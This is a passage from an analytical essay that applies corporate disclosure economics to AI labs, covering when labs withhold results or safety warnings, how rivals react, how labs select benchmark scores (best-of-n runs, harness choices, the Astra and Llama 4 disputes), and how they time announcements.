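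Neither model explains why a lab would withhold an excellent result while publishing mediocre ones. In Dye's model with these numbers, a silent lab is always valued below an average one, however unlikely it is that the lab has a result. The cutoff for publishing therefore never rises above 0.5, and a lab with an above-average result would always want to publish it.

Outsiders can sometimes tell afterwards that a firm was withholding information. Kwon describes managers who stay silent until investors independently learn some bad news, and then release information showing that things aren't as bad as feared. The AI equivalent might be a lab that publishes its own score only after an independent leaderboard has posted a lower one. The lab's late release would be weaker evidence of withholding, because the lab could have run the test after seeing the leaderboard.

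According to Smith, managers also volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or because investors may sue them for withholding it. Both reasons apply to labs, and the threat of lawsuits matters more to Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly. So we should expect labs to publish some poor results even where the simple models predict they won't.

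### When a rival is listening

Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model includes a rival that reads the same announcements as the investors. If the rival concludes that the firm is doing well enough, it acts in a way that hurts the firm. A firm with good news therefore has to choose between disclosing it to raise its valuation and withholding it to avoid provoking the rival.

Using the formulas in Suijs, suppose the rival acts whenever it believes the result is worth 0.5 or more, and that this costs the lab 0.4. Publishing is otherwise free. There is an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour) that looks like this:

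| Result | What the lab does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.38 | Withholds | Outsiders value a silent lab at 0.38, which is more than the result is worth |
| 0.38 to 0.5 | Publishes | The result beats silence and doesn't provoke the rival |
| 0.5 to about 0.78 | Withholds | After the rival's response, the lab would keep less than 0.38 |
| Above about 0.78 | Publishes | The result is good enough to be worth the rival's response |

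Labs with strong results can stay silent without provoking a response from the rival because labs with weak results stay silent too. If only strong labs stayed silent, the rival would treat silence as a sign of strength and respond to it. Since both kinds stay silent, the rival's best guess about a silent lab is 0.38, and it doesn't respond.

A missing result could therefore be a bad score or quite a good one, so silence is harder to interpret than in Verrecchia's and Dye's models. But this model also has an equilibrium with full disclosure, so it shows that labs can hide good results but doesn't predict that they will.

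Suijs shows that even a small fixed cost of publishing rules out full disclosure and can produce complete silence. With a fixed cost of 0.1, labs publish nothing if the rival's trigger is just above 0.5 and its response costs at least 0.4. Other values produce an equilibrium in which labs publish their worst and best results and hide the ones in between. A lab could gain from looking slow in this case, because a poor result shows the rival that the lab isn't worth attacking, which makes publishing it worth the cost.

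### When the announcement is a safety warning

In these models, the firm is usually trying to get a better valuation from an investor. A lab that issues a safety warning is instead trying to get other people to act on a danger. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that finds real evidence of a dangerous capability and has to decide whether to publish it.

A lab's warning about a dangerous capability helps defenders, for instance by prompting software companies to fix a flaw. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced models, so the warning also suggests to a rival that the lab is ahead. The rival can then keep its planned pace or accelerate, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. The warning gives it a reason to be careful, because rushing now looks riskier, but also a reason to hurry, because it may be behind.

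The model can be worked through with the following numbers:

- Among labs that find such a danger, 60% are advanced ($q = 0.6$).
- The rival gains from accelerating only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the sender is advanced ($u = 0.4$).
- A warning is worth 1.4 to the lab that sends it ($b = 1.4$).
- If the rival accelerates, an advanced lab loses 2 ($K_H = 2$) and a less advanced lab loses 1 ($K_L = 1$), because the advanced lab has a bigger lead to lose.
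- Preparing the warning costs the lab anything from 0 to 4, with every amount equally likely ($C = 4$). This covers work such as getting the evidence checked and removing details that would help attackers.

If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of lab would warn whenever the preparation cost less than 1.4, which is 35% of the time. Advanced labs would send 60% of those warnings, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, an advanced lab would lose 2 and gain only 1.4 by warning, so it would never warn. Every warning would then come from a less advanced lab, so the rival would be wasting its effort by accelerating.

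The equilibrium lies in between. Ding's formula for the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning is

$$x = \frac{b}{b^\dagger}, \qquad b^\dagger = K_H + \frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H - K_L)}{q-u}$$

as long as $q$ is above $u$ and $b$ is below $b^\dagger$. Here $b^\dagger$ is 2.8, so the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. An advanced lab expects to lose 1 from this and warns only if the preparation costs less than 0.4, which is 10% of the time. A less advanced lab expects to lose 0.5, so it warns if the cost is below 0.9, or 22.5% of the time. Advanced labs then send exactly 40% of the warnings, and the rival is indifferent between accelerating and waiting.

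So the labs with the most to tell the public about AI progress are also the most likely to stay quiet, even though they have found the same danger as other labs. Anyone who read only the published warnings would underestimate how advanced the frontier is.

### Why rewarding warnings also speeds up the race

It seems obvious that if labs warn too rarely, someone should reward them for it. In Ding's model a subsidy does produce more warnings, but the rival also accelerates after a larger share of them. If a subsidy of 0.56 raises the value of a warning from 1.4 to 1.96, the numbers change as follows:

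| | No subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn when they find a danger | 10% | 14% |
| Less advanced labs that warn when they find a danger | 22.5% | 31.5% |
| Warnings that come from advanced labs | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | 50% | 70% |
| Dangerous findings that lead the rival to accelerate | 7.5% | 14.7% |

If the rival kept accelerating after only half of warnings, the subsidy would raise advanced labs' share of warnings to about 50% by drawing more of them in. The rival would then gain by accelerating more often, which would lead some advanced labs to drop out again until their share returned to 40%. An official who checked whether the warnings were true and how advanced the senders were would see no change, even though the subsidy had almost doubled the number of times the rival accelerated.

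However, Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if a lab's only reason to warn is that it would suffer from an accident too. Such a lab wouldn't send a warning if it expected the rival's reaction to do more harm than the warning prevented. The proof no longer holds if the lab gets something else out of warning, such as publicity. The dispute about whether safety warnings are marketing therefore matters in practice, because a lab that warns partly for the attention may do so even when the warning makes an accident more likely.

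In Ding's main numerical example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and an acceleration by the rival raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk overall only if the rival accelerates after fewer than three-quarters of them. A modest subsidy lowers the risk in this example, but a large one leads the rival to accelerate after more than three-quarters of warnings. If the lab would bear enough of the damage from an accident, the best subsidy is zero.

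A confidential channel to defenders works better in the model. Suppose a private report is worth 1.2 to the lab, compared with 1.4 for a public one, because fewer defenders hear about the danger. In the worked case, the rival's rate of acceleration after a public warning falls from 50% to 10%. If it accelerated more often than that, every advanced lab would report privately, and the rival would no longer gain by accelerating after a public warning. With the channel, advanced labs report 30% of the dangers they find, publicly or privately, and less advanced labs report 32.5%. Defenders hear about more dangers, and the rival has fewer reasons to accelerate. In Ding's own example, adding such a channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

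All of this depends on the rival not hearing about the private reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses a related problem: if a lab reveals that it is moving a lot of its computing power to internal use, competitors may feel forced to accelerate their own AI research. As a compromise, the lab could publish a normalised figure or a general summary, which would let outsiders follow the trend without seeing exactly how it divides its computing power.

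### The Mythos Preview warning

Ding's first motivating case is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. It gave access to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before similar models became common. Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, was also a launch partner in this defensive effort.

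The announcement withheld details of unfixed flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the document's contents, but anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code and check that it matches. Anthropic promised to release the documents once its disclosure process was complete, at most 135 days after reporting each flaw. A lab can use this method to prove later that it had a result without revealing the result now, but the method doesn't show how many disappointing results the lab left out.

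OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme a week later and introduced a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". But the programme had existed since February, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents the expansion as preparation for OpenAI's own upcoming models. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Acceleration in the theoretical model means bringing forward research on more capable AI, not giving defenders more access.

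Anthropic's warning also differs from the one in Ding's model, where a warning proves only that a danger exists and the rival has to guess how advanced the sender is. Anthropic published benchmark scores and a 244-page model card alongside its warning. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time it had published a card for a model it wasn't selling. OpenAI could therefore read about Anthropic's progress directly and didn't need to infer it from the warning.

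### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem

The second case is a much clearer example of a rival reacting to news, although the news wasn't a safety warning. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. After about 88 hours, a group of around 10,000 AI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and Altman said of the rumours, which were about Anthropic's models, "We were curious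 if ours could do it too."

This is good evidence that news of a rival's success can lead a lab to redirect a great deal of computing power within days. But OpenAI also gives another reason for the effort: its new model had just made a large jump in performance. It had been training that model since 28 August, before it heard the rumours. On 1 September it changed how it used the model, and we don't know whether the rumours affected any training run. Ding uses the case to show that labs respond to signals of progress, not to prove that safety warnings cause acceleration.

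The rumour also exaggerated the result. OpenAI later learned that it came from work by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity rather than Navier–Stokes itself. The models assume that a rival that hears nothing makes a sensible average guess, but a real rival may hear an exaggerated story instead. Keeping a result quiet can then provoke a rival more than publishing it would. A confidential report to defenders could leak in the same way.

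### How realistic are the assumptions?

All these theoretical models assume that published reports are true. That is reasonable for a company's accounts, which auditors check, but AI labs have had to find substitutes for auditors. For Mythos Preview, the main substitute was giving outside testers access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Anthropic's central claim therefore has independent support, but it is less clear how exceptional the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

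Rivals may dismiss a warning they can't check. Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an April interview. Believing this gives rivals less reason to accelerate, but it also gives software companies less reason to fix flaws in their software. Doubt about whether reports are true also weakens unravelling, because a lab with a good result can no longer be sure that publishing will set it apart from a lab with a bad one.

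Ding's model has only one rival, while Anthropic has several. A warning that most labs ignore can still speed up the race if one of them reacts. Ding also considers a rival whose cost of accelerating is uncertain and finds that a subsidy still increases both warnings and acceleration, but this doesn't capture several labs watching each other.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models many labs and finds that more openness can slow them down. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, and each would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. This is consistent with Ding's result because the two models involve different kinds of disclosure. Rivals learn from a safety warning that someone may be ahead, but the warning doesn't help them catch up. Publishing all the research removes the lead,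 so there is less to race for. Labs rarely publish everything, and the result depends on every lab doing so.

The rival in Ding's model also decides only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a longer race, in which firms have agreed to limit their pace but can see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, so breaking the agreement becomes more tempting. A lab that wants to cheat on a shared slowdown would therefore keep its best results private, even if publishing them had no other drawback.

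The most important factor is whether the rival can still catch up. In Ding's model it can, so news of a lead makes it work harder. If the lead were too large to close, the same news would make the rival give up, and an advanced lab would have a reason to announce its progress. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, found that some ordinary companies likewise gain by hiding information and others by sharing it, depending on how they compete and what they know. In *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, announcing an innovation discourages a competitor by revealing how efficient the firm has become, but the same announcement also lets the competitor copy some of what it learns.

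GPT-5.5's scores suggest that a rival could close Mythos Preview's lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people react when they are losing by pairing participants as rival companies for at least five rounds. They could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Strangers playing a short game aren't much like the managers of an AI lab, but the result supports Ding's assumption that a trailing rival will take more risks instead of giving up. If labs behave the same way, the leader has the strongest reason to keep quiet when the race is close, which is also when outsiders would find it hardest to tell who is ahead.

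## Do labs choose the scores that make them look best?

The same model can get many different scores on the same benchmark, depending on how the lab runs the test, and all of them can be genuine. A lab that publishes a result therefore has to choose which score to report, and the launch post usually includes only one.

### The choices behind one score

A checkpoint is a copy of a model from some point in its training. Shortly before a launch, a lab may have several good checkpoints, each slightly better on some tests and worse on others.

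The lab then sets the reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. More effort usually raises the score, but not always. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that OpenAI reports the score from whichever effort level did best on each test.

The model also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, controls its memory and often sets time limits. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on a test of writing attacks for recent software flaws when limited to 300 turns, and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

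A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

Many tests use another AI model to grade the answers. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models that work with images and text grade each other's conversations. The strictest grader gave an average mark of 0.404 and the most lenient gave 0.720. That gap is slightly wider than the one between the worst and best models, which scored 0.334 and 0.629. All eleven also favoured their own conversations, by an average of 2.6 points.

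A lab also decides which rival models to show and where to get their scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Only 8 of the teams reran the rival models under a single set-up, while 22 copied at least some scores from other reports. Sometimes a team cannot run the rival model, but a gap between a copied score and the team's own may come from differences in testing rather than in the models.

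OpenAI's tables for Astra have 40 rows, 13 of which give no competitor's score. Some of these omissions have a good reason. For three of the science tests, OpenAI explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable models refuse most of the questions. The tables also include five tests on which a Claude model beats Astra, so OpenAI did not leave out every unflattering comparison.

Finally, a lab can leave a test out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which the best models score close to the maximum. The labs probably omitted them because they have become so easy, but according to the paper, a developer may also drop a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

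The choices multiply. Three checkpoints, six effort levels and two harnesses already give 36 possible scores for one model on one test.

### Adjusted profits

Companies have a similar choice when they report profits. Besides the profit that accounting standards define, many report an "adjusted" profit, which leaves out costs that managers consider unrepresentative, such as closing a factory. Suppose a firm earns $92 million under the standards and analysts expected $100 million. If it leaves out $10 million of closure costs, it can report an adjusted profit of $102 million and beat the forecast. That may be reasonable if the firm rarely closes factories, but its managers choose which costs to exclude knowing whether the adjusted profit will beat the forecast.

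*Do managers define non-GAAP earnings to meet or beat analyst forecasts?* (Doyle, Jennings and Soliman, 2013) found evidence that managers opportunistically choose what to exclude from earnings so that they reach analysts' forecasts. It also found that investors discount good news when it comes with such exclusions.

Listed American companies that publish an adjusted profit must also give the most comparable standard figure and show how they got from one to the other, which lets researchers study the adjustments. A benchmark score rarely comes with a standard figure, so a reader can't see how much of it depends on the lab's adjustments.

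### The arithmetic of picking the best run

Even with every setting fixed, a model won't get exactly the same score twice, because its answers involve some randomness. Suppose its true average on a benchmark is 70%, and its scores on repeated runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the lab runs the test $n$ times and reports the best score, the expected result is

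$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma m_n, \qquad m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\mu$ is the true average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The term $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the probability that all the other runs score below $x$. For ten independent runs, $m_{10}$ is about 1.54, so the best is on average $1.54 \times 1.5 \approx 2.3$ points above the true average.

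| Runs | Expected best score | Excess over the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 70.8% | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 71.7% | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 72.3% | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 73.4% | 3.4 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, so a lab can get it without a large or deliberate effort. A gap of 2.3 points is enough to determine which model leads on many benchmarks. In OpenAI's own table, Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0.

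If a lab reports the best of ten runs at every launch, all its scores are about 2.3 points too high but the trend is right, as with the constant inflation in Stein's model of company profits. If it reports a single run for one model and the best of ten for the next, it overstates the improvement between them by about 2.3 points.

Picking the best run also smooths the series of reported scores. The best of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 for a single run, so a lab that always reports its best score will show steadier progress even if it isn't trying to. The average of ten runs would be steadier still, at about 0.5, and wouldn't overstate the model's typical score.

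### The revisions to Astra's scores

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026 with a post that it changed several times over the following day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. OpenAI first told Fortune that a software bug had caused the withdrawal, then said an internet outage had caused it, and finally said it couldn't disclose the reason but that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the benchmark scores.

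The table shows the changes Forlini reported and the figures in a later copy of the post. The starting figure for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, comes from a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch.

| Score | At first | Changed to | Later copy | Effect of the change on Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Widened |
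| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Narrowed |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% | Widened |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Widened |
| Sol, internal ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Narrowed |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | Widened |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Narrowed |
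| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | Narrowed |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 98.6% | 99.99% | 99.9% | Widened |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the checkpoint and settings typically still shift in the last days before a launch.

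TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concluded that the pattern "runs mostly one way". The table only weakly supports that. Five of the nine changes widened Astra's lead and four narrowed it, which is about what we'd expect if OpenAI was correcting errors regardless of direction. Two of those four raised the scores of Sol, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI lost little by making them. But OpenAI also raised two of Anthropic's health scores, which it had no reason to do if it only wanted to make Astra look better.

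Random noise is a poor explanation for some of the changes. The two hallucination rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and later returned to exactly their old values. Two new runs would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so OpenAI probably changed how it ran or graded the test and then restored the earlier results. Outsiders can't check this because Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions. A rate of 4.2% could easily halve by chance with 100 questions, where the standard error is about 2 points, but would be very unlikely to with 1,000, where it is about 0.6.

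Fable 5.1's fall of nearly ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4 seems to amount to only four problems, since the scores in OpenAI's table fit a set of 41. Still, OpenAI later returned to 87.8%, which suggests that the lower figures were mistakes. Readers on launch day saw a much larger lead than the one OpenAI eventually settled on.

The more serious problem is that OpenAI made these changes quietly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated log of revisions, but Forlini had to reconstruct the changes to the launch post from archived copies.

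### Was Astra's 99.9% fair?

OpenAI's reported ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-6 Astra apparently rose from 98.6% in its draft to 99.9% in its launch post because the two used results from different effort levels. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists 98.6% at "max" effort and 99.9% at "high" effort, one of six levels. Using the higher score is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy of reporting the highest result.

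Changing the harness had a much bigger effect. Astra scored at most 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and relies on the model to select which notes to keep. The harness used for the 99.9% score preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. Astra scored 96.7% under that harness even with reasoning effort set to "none".

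OpenAI had already argued for these settings in a July post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said that the standard harness made Sol work out each game afresh after every move, which isn't how customers use the model. Turning on the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of output tokens (the fragments of text a model writes) to a sixth.

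Both scores for Astra are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 99.9% measures how well the model plays when it uses OpenAI's own tools, which are available to any developer. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI also disclosed its choice of harness in a footnote.

The comparison with Sol is harder to defend. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which comes from the standard harness. The footnote mentions the different harness only for Astra. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, as TNW points out after admitting that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison. Sol would have scored higher with OpenAI's settings. If they had tripled its score on the private games, as they did on the public ones, it would have reached about 22%.

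OpenAI may have had an innocent reason. Its July result came from the public games, and it may not have had a score for Sol on the private ones with the new settings. But it knew how much the settings mattered, and although Astra was a huge advance on either basis, the table made the improvement look bigger than it was.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, much as a listed company reports both its standard and adjusted profit. The test can now barely separate the best models. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* showed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scoring above 97%.

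### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

An earlier dispute was about the choice of model. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is a leaderboard where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version".

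People couldn't download that version. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), though many models ranked near it had almost the same score.

Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its results. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving Meta on poor terms and had been little involved in its language models for years, so he may not have known the details. Still, few people that senior have said this about their own company's scores.

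Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that companies had also been choosing between models before launch. They analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected random battles and identified the anonymous models in them. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images, and that Google had tested 10. Companies could withhold the scores of variants they didn't release.

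The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. As an experiment, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was only noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the best of several scores benefits from noise. With a margin of error of about 21 points either way, the standard error is about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

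The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the effect. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that these figures depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In the formula for the best of several runs, these three gains correspond to standard deviations of roughly 65, 27 and 5 points, so the two sides disagree about how much the variants' scores differ, and why.

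If the variants' scores differ only by luck, the winner's advantage disappears as new votes come in, as Arena says. If one variant is better at pleasing voters, its advantage lasts, and Arena considers this good because the leaderboard has helped the company find its best model. But a model that pleases voters isn't necessarily better at anything else. Willison argued that Arena's reply also ignored the information lost when a company quietly drops its other variants, since their scores would show how well the company is doing at building models.

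Arena has changed some of its rules since then. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from before a model's release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which removes most of the benefit of a lucky early score. A company that gets an early listing must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses the problem that arose with Llama 4. Companies can still test several variants privately and withdraw the ones they don't like, so the public sees only the rest.

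### Do labs' scores hold up when others run the tests?

Rerunning a lab's tests independently is the most direct way to check its scores, but this is rare and usually happens late. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that labs supply most of the scores for leading models, and that outside verification takes weeks to months. *The novelty exposed* found that only 8 of the 40 technical reports included any test by a third party.

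*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of scores, with about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its lead author, Reuel, also commented on Astra. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Results from several organisations could be compared in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

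This shows that a score often depends on who runs the test. It doesn't show that labs inflate their scores, because the main findings don't break the differences down by whose score was higher, and the threshold doesn't account for random variation. Developers did disclose less than outsiders about how they ran the tests. In the 180 pairings that both had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders gave 16.6% of them.

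Other evidence weakly suggests that developers' scores are inflated. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers on certain benchmarks. But a lower score can also result from an outsider's mistake. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes reruns of three models on fourteen benchmarks that sometimes disagreed with the official results for mundane reasons. In one case, the official run had recorded blank answers from a model and scored them zero, while the rerun got real answers and a slightly higher score.

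The best test of selection comes from embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers to make it easier to search. Their results depend on the wording of a short instruction. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) used AI models to generate about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 tasks and tried them on six embedding models. They then checked where each model's published score fell among the 40 or so results.

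If developers picked instructions at random, about half the published scores would be above the median across instructions. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above it. One model could move from fifth place to third if it were tested with its best instructions and the others with their defaults. But some published scores, especially for the BGE family of models, were far below what an ordinary instruction would have produced, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look good.

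Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that this needn't be deliberate. A developer tries several instructions while building the model, keeps the one that works and reports the score it gives. This could easily happen at a large lab too, but their study covered small models, and nobody has published an equivalent study of the settings behind frontier launch posts.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading lab had published a score with ten on which none had. If labs were training for the tests they publish, or choosing tests that suit their models, their models should look more capable on the first group. The difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a bias of two or three points, but it is some evidence against a large one.

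### Telling noise, best effort and selection apart

A high score can come from a lucky run, from an honest attempt to get the most out of a model, or from choosing the best of several results. These explanations imply different results when somebody tests the model again.

| | New run with the lab's settings | Outside run with standard settings | Corrections after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Higher or lower equally often | Higher or lower equally often | Go both ways |
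| Best effort | About the same | Lower, because of the settings | Go both ways |
| Selection among runs | Lower on average | Lower on average | Mostly favour the lab |

A new run with the lab's own settings is the most useful of these, because it helps distinguish a score that reflects the lab's best effort from one that reflects selection. One benchmark isn't enough, though. If a lab has reported the best of ten runs and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a new run will be 2.3 points lower on average, but that difference will have a standard deviation of about 1.7. Averaged over four benchmarks, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so a drop of 2.3 points is hard to dismiss as luck. Outsiders could do this cheaply for any released model if labs published their full settings.

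Outsiders can't tell from new runs whether a lab chose its settings because they suited the model. They would need a log of every run the lab made, with the date, checkpoint and settings, to see where the published score falls among the rest. Giving rival models equally good harnesses would also help. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed all the levels with Nvidia's harness. Part of a lab's apparent lead may therefore come from the effort it puts into its own model.

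*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists the benchmarks in the main tables of five 2026 release reports and keeps those that appear in at least two of them. Researchers could start with this method to identify tests that a lab leaves out. An outsider could then run the missing tests and compare the results with what the model's other scores predict. Scores near 100% would suggest that the lab dropped a test because it was too easy, while scores that repeatedly fell below the prediction would suggest that it was hiding weaknesses.

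## Do labs time their announcements strategically?

AI labs choose when to publish their scores as well as which ones to publish. They have no fixed schedule, so they have more freedom over timing than listed companies, which must report their profits every quarter. Those companies still have some freedom over the day and hour of each report, and more over news that falls between reports. Accounting researchers have found signs that managers use this freedom strategically, though they disagree about how well this works.

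### How companies time bad news

A manager who learns bad news may withhold it and hope that things improve. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for evidence of this in share prices. Suppose a firm has three pieces of good news and three of bad, each worth 1% of its share price. If the manager announces each piece of good news as it arrives but saves the bad news and announces it all at once, investors see three rises of 1% and one fall of 3%. Bad announcements should therefore move prices more than good ones.

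Kothari, Shu and Wysocki found this pattern for changes in dividends and for managers' own profit forecasts. *The Effect of News*, a review of their study from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, adds that the difference shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, an American rule against telling favoured investors first. This fits the theory, since the rule made it harder to leak good news early. The evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't see when managers learned the news.

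Managers can also release bad news when fewer people are paying attention. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2008) compared 8,166 profit announcements made on Fridays with 135,417 on other weekdays between 1995 and 2006. The immediate price reaction was 15% weaker on Fridays and the delayed reaction was 70% stronger. About 60% of the total reaction to Friday news was delayed, compared with 40% for other days.

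In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, a manager who cares about today's share price holds sufficiently bad news until Friday, while one who cares only about the long-term price has no preference, because the day of the announcement doesn't affect it. An earlier draft, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to fall short of analysts' forecasts.

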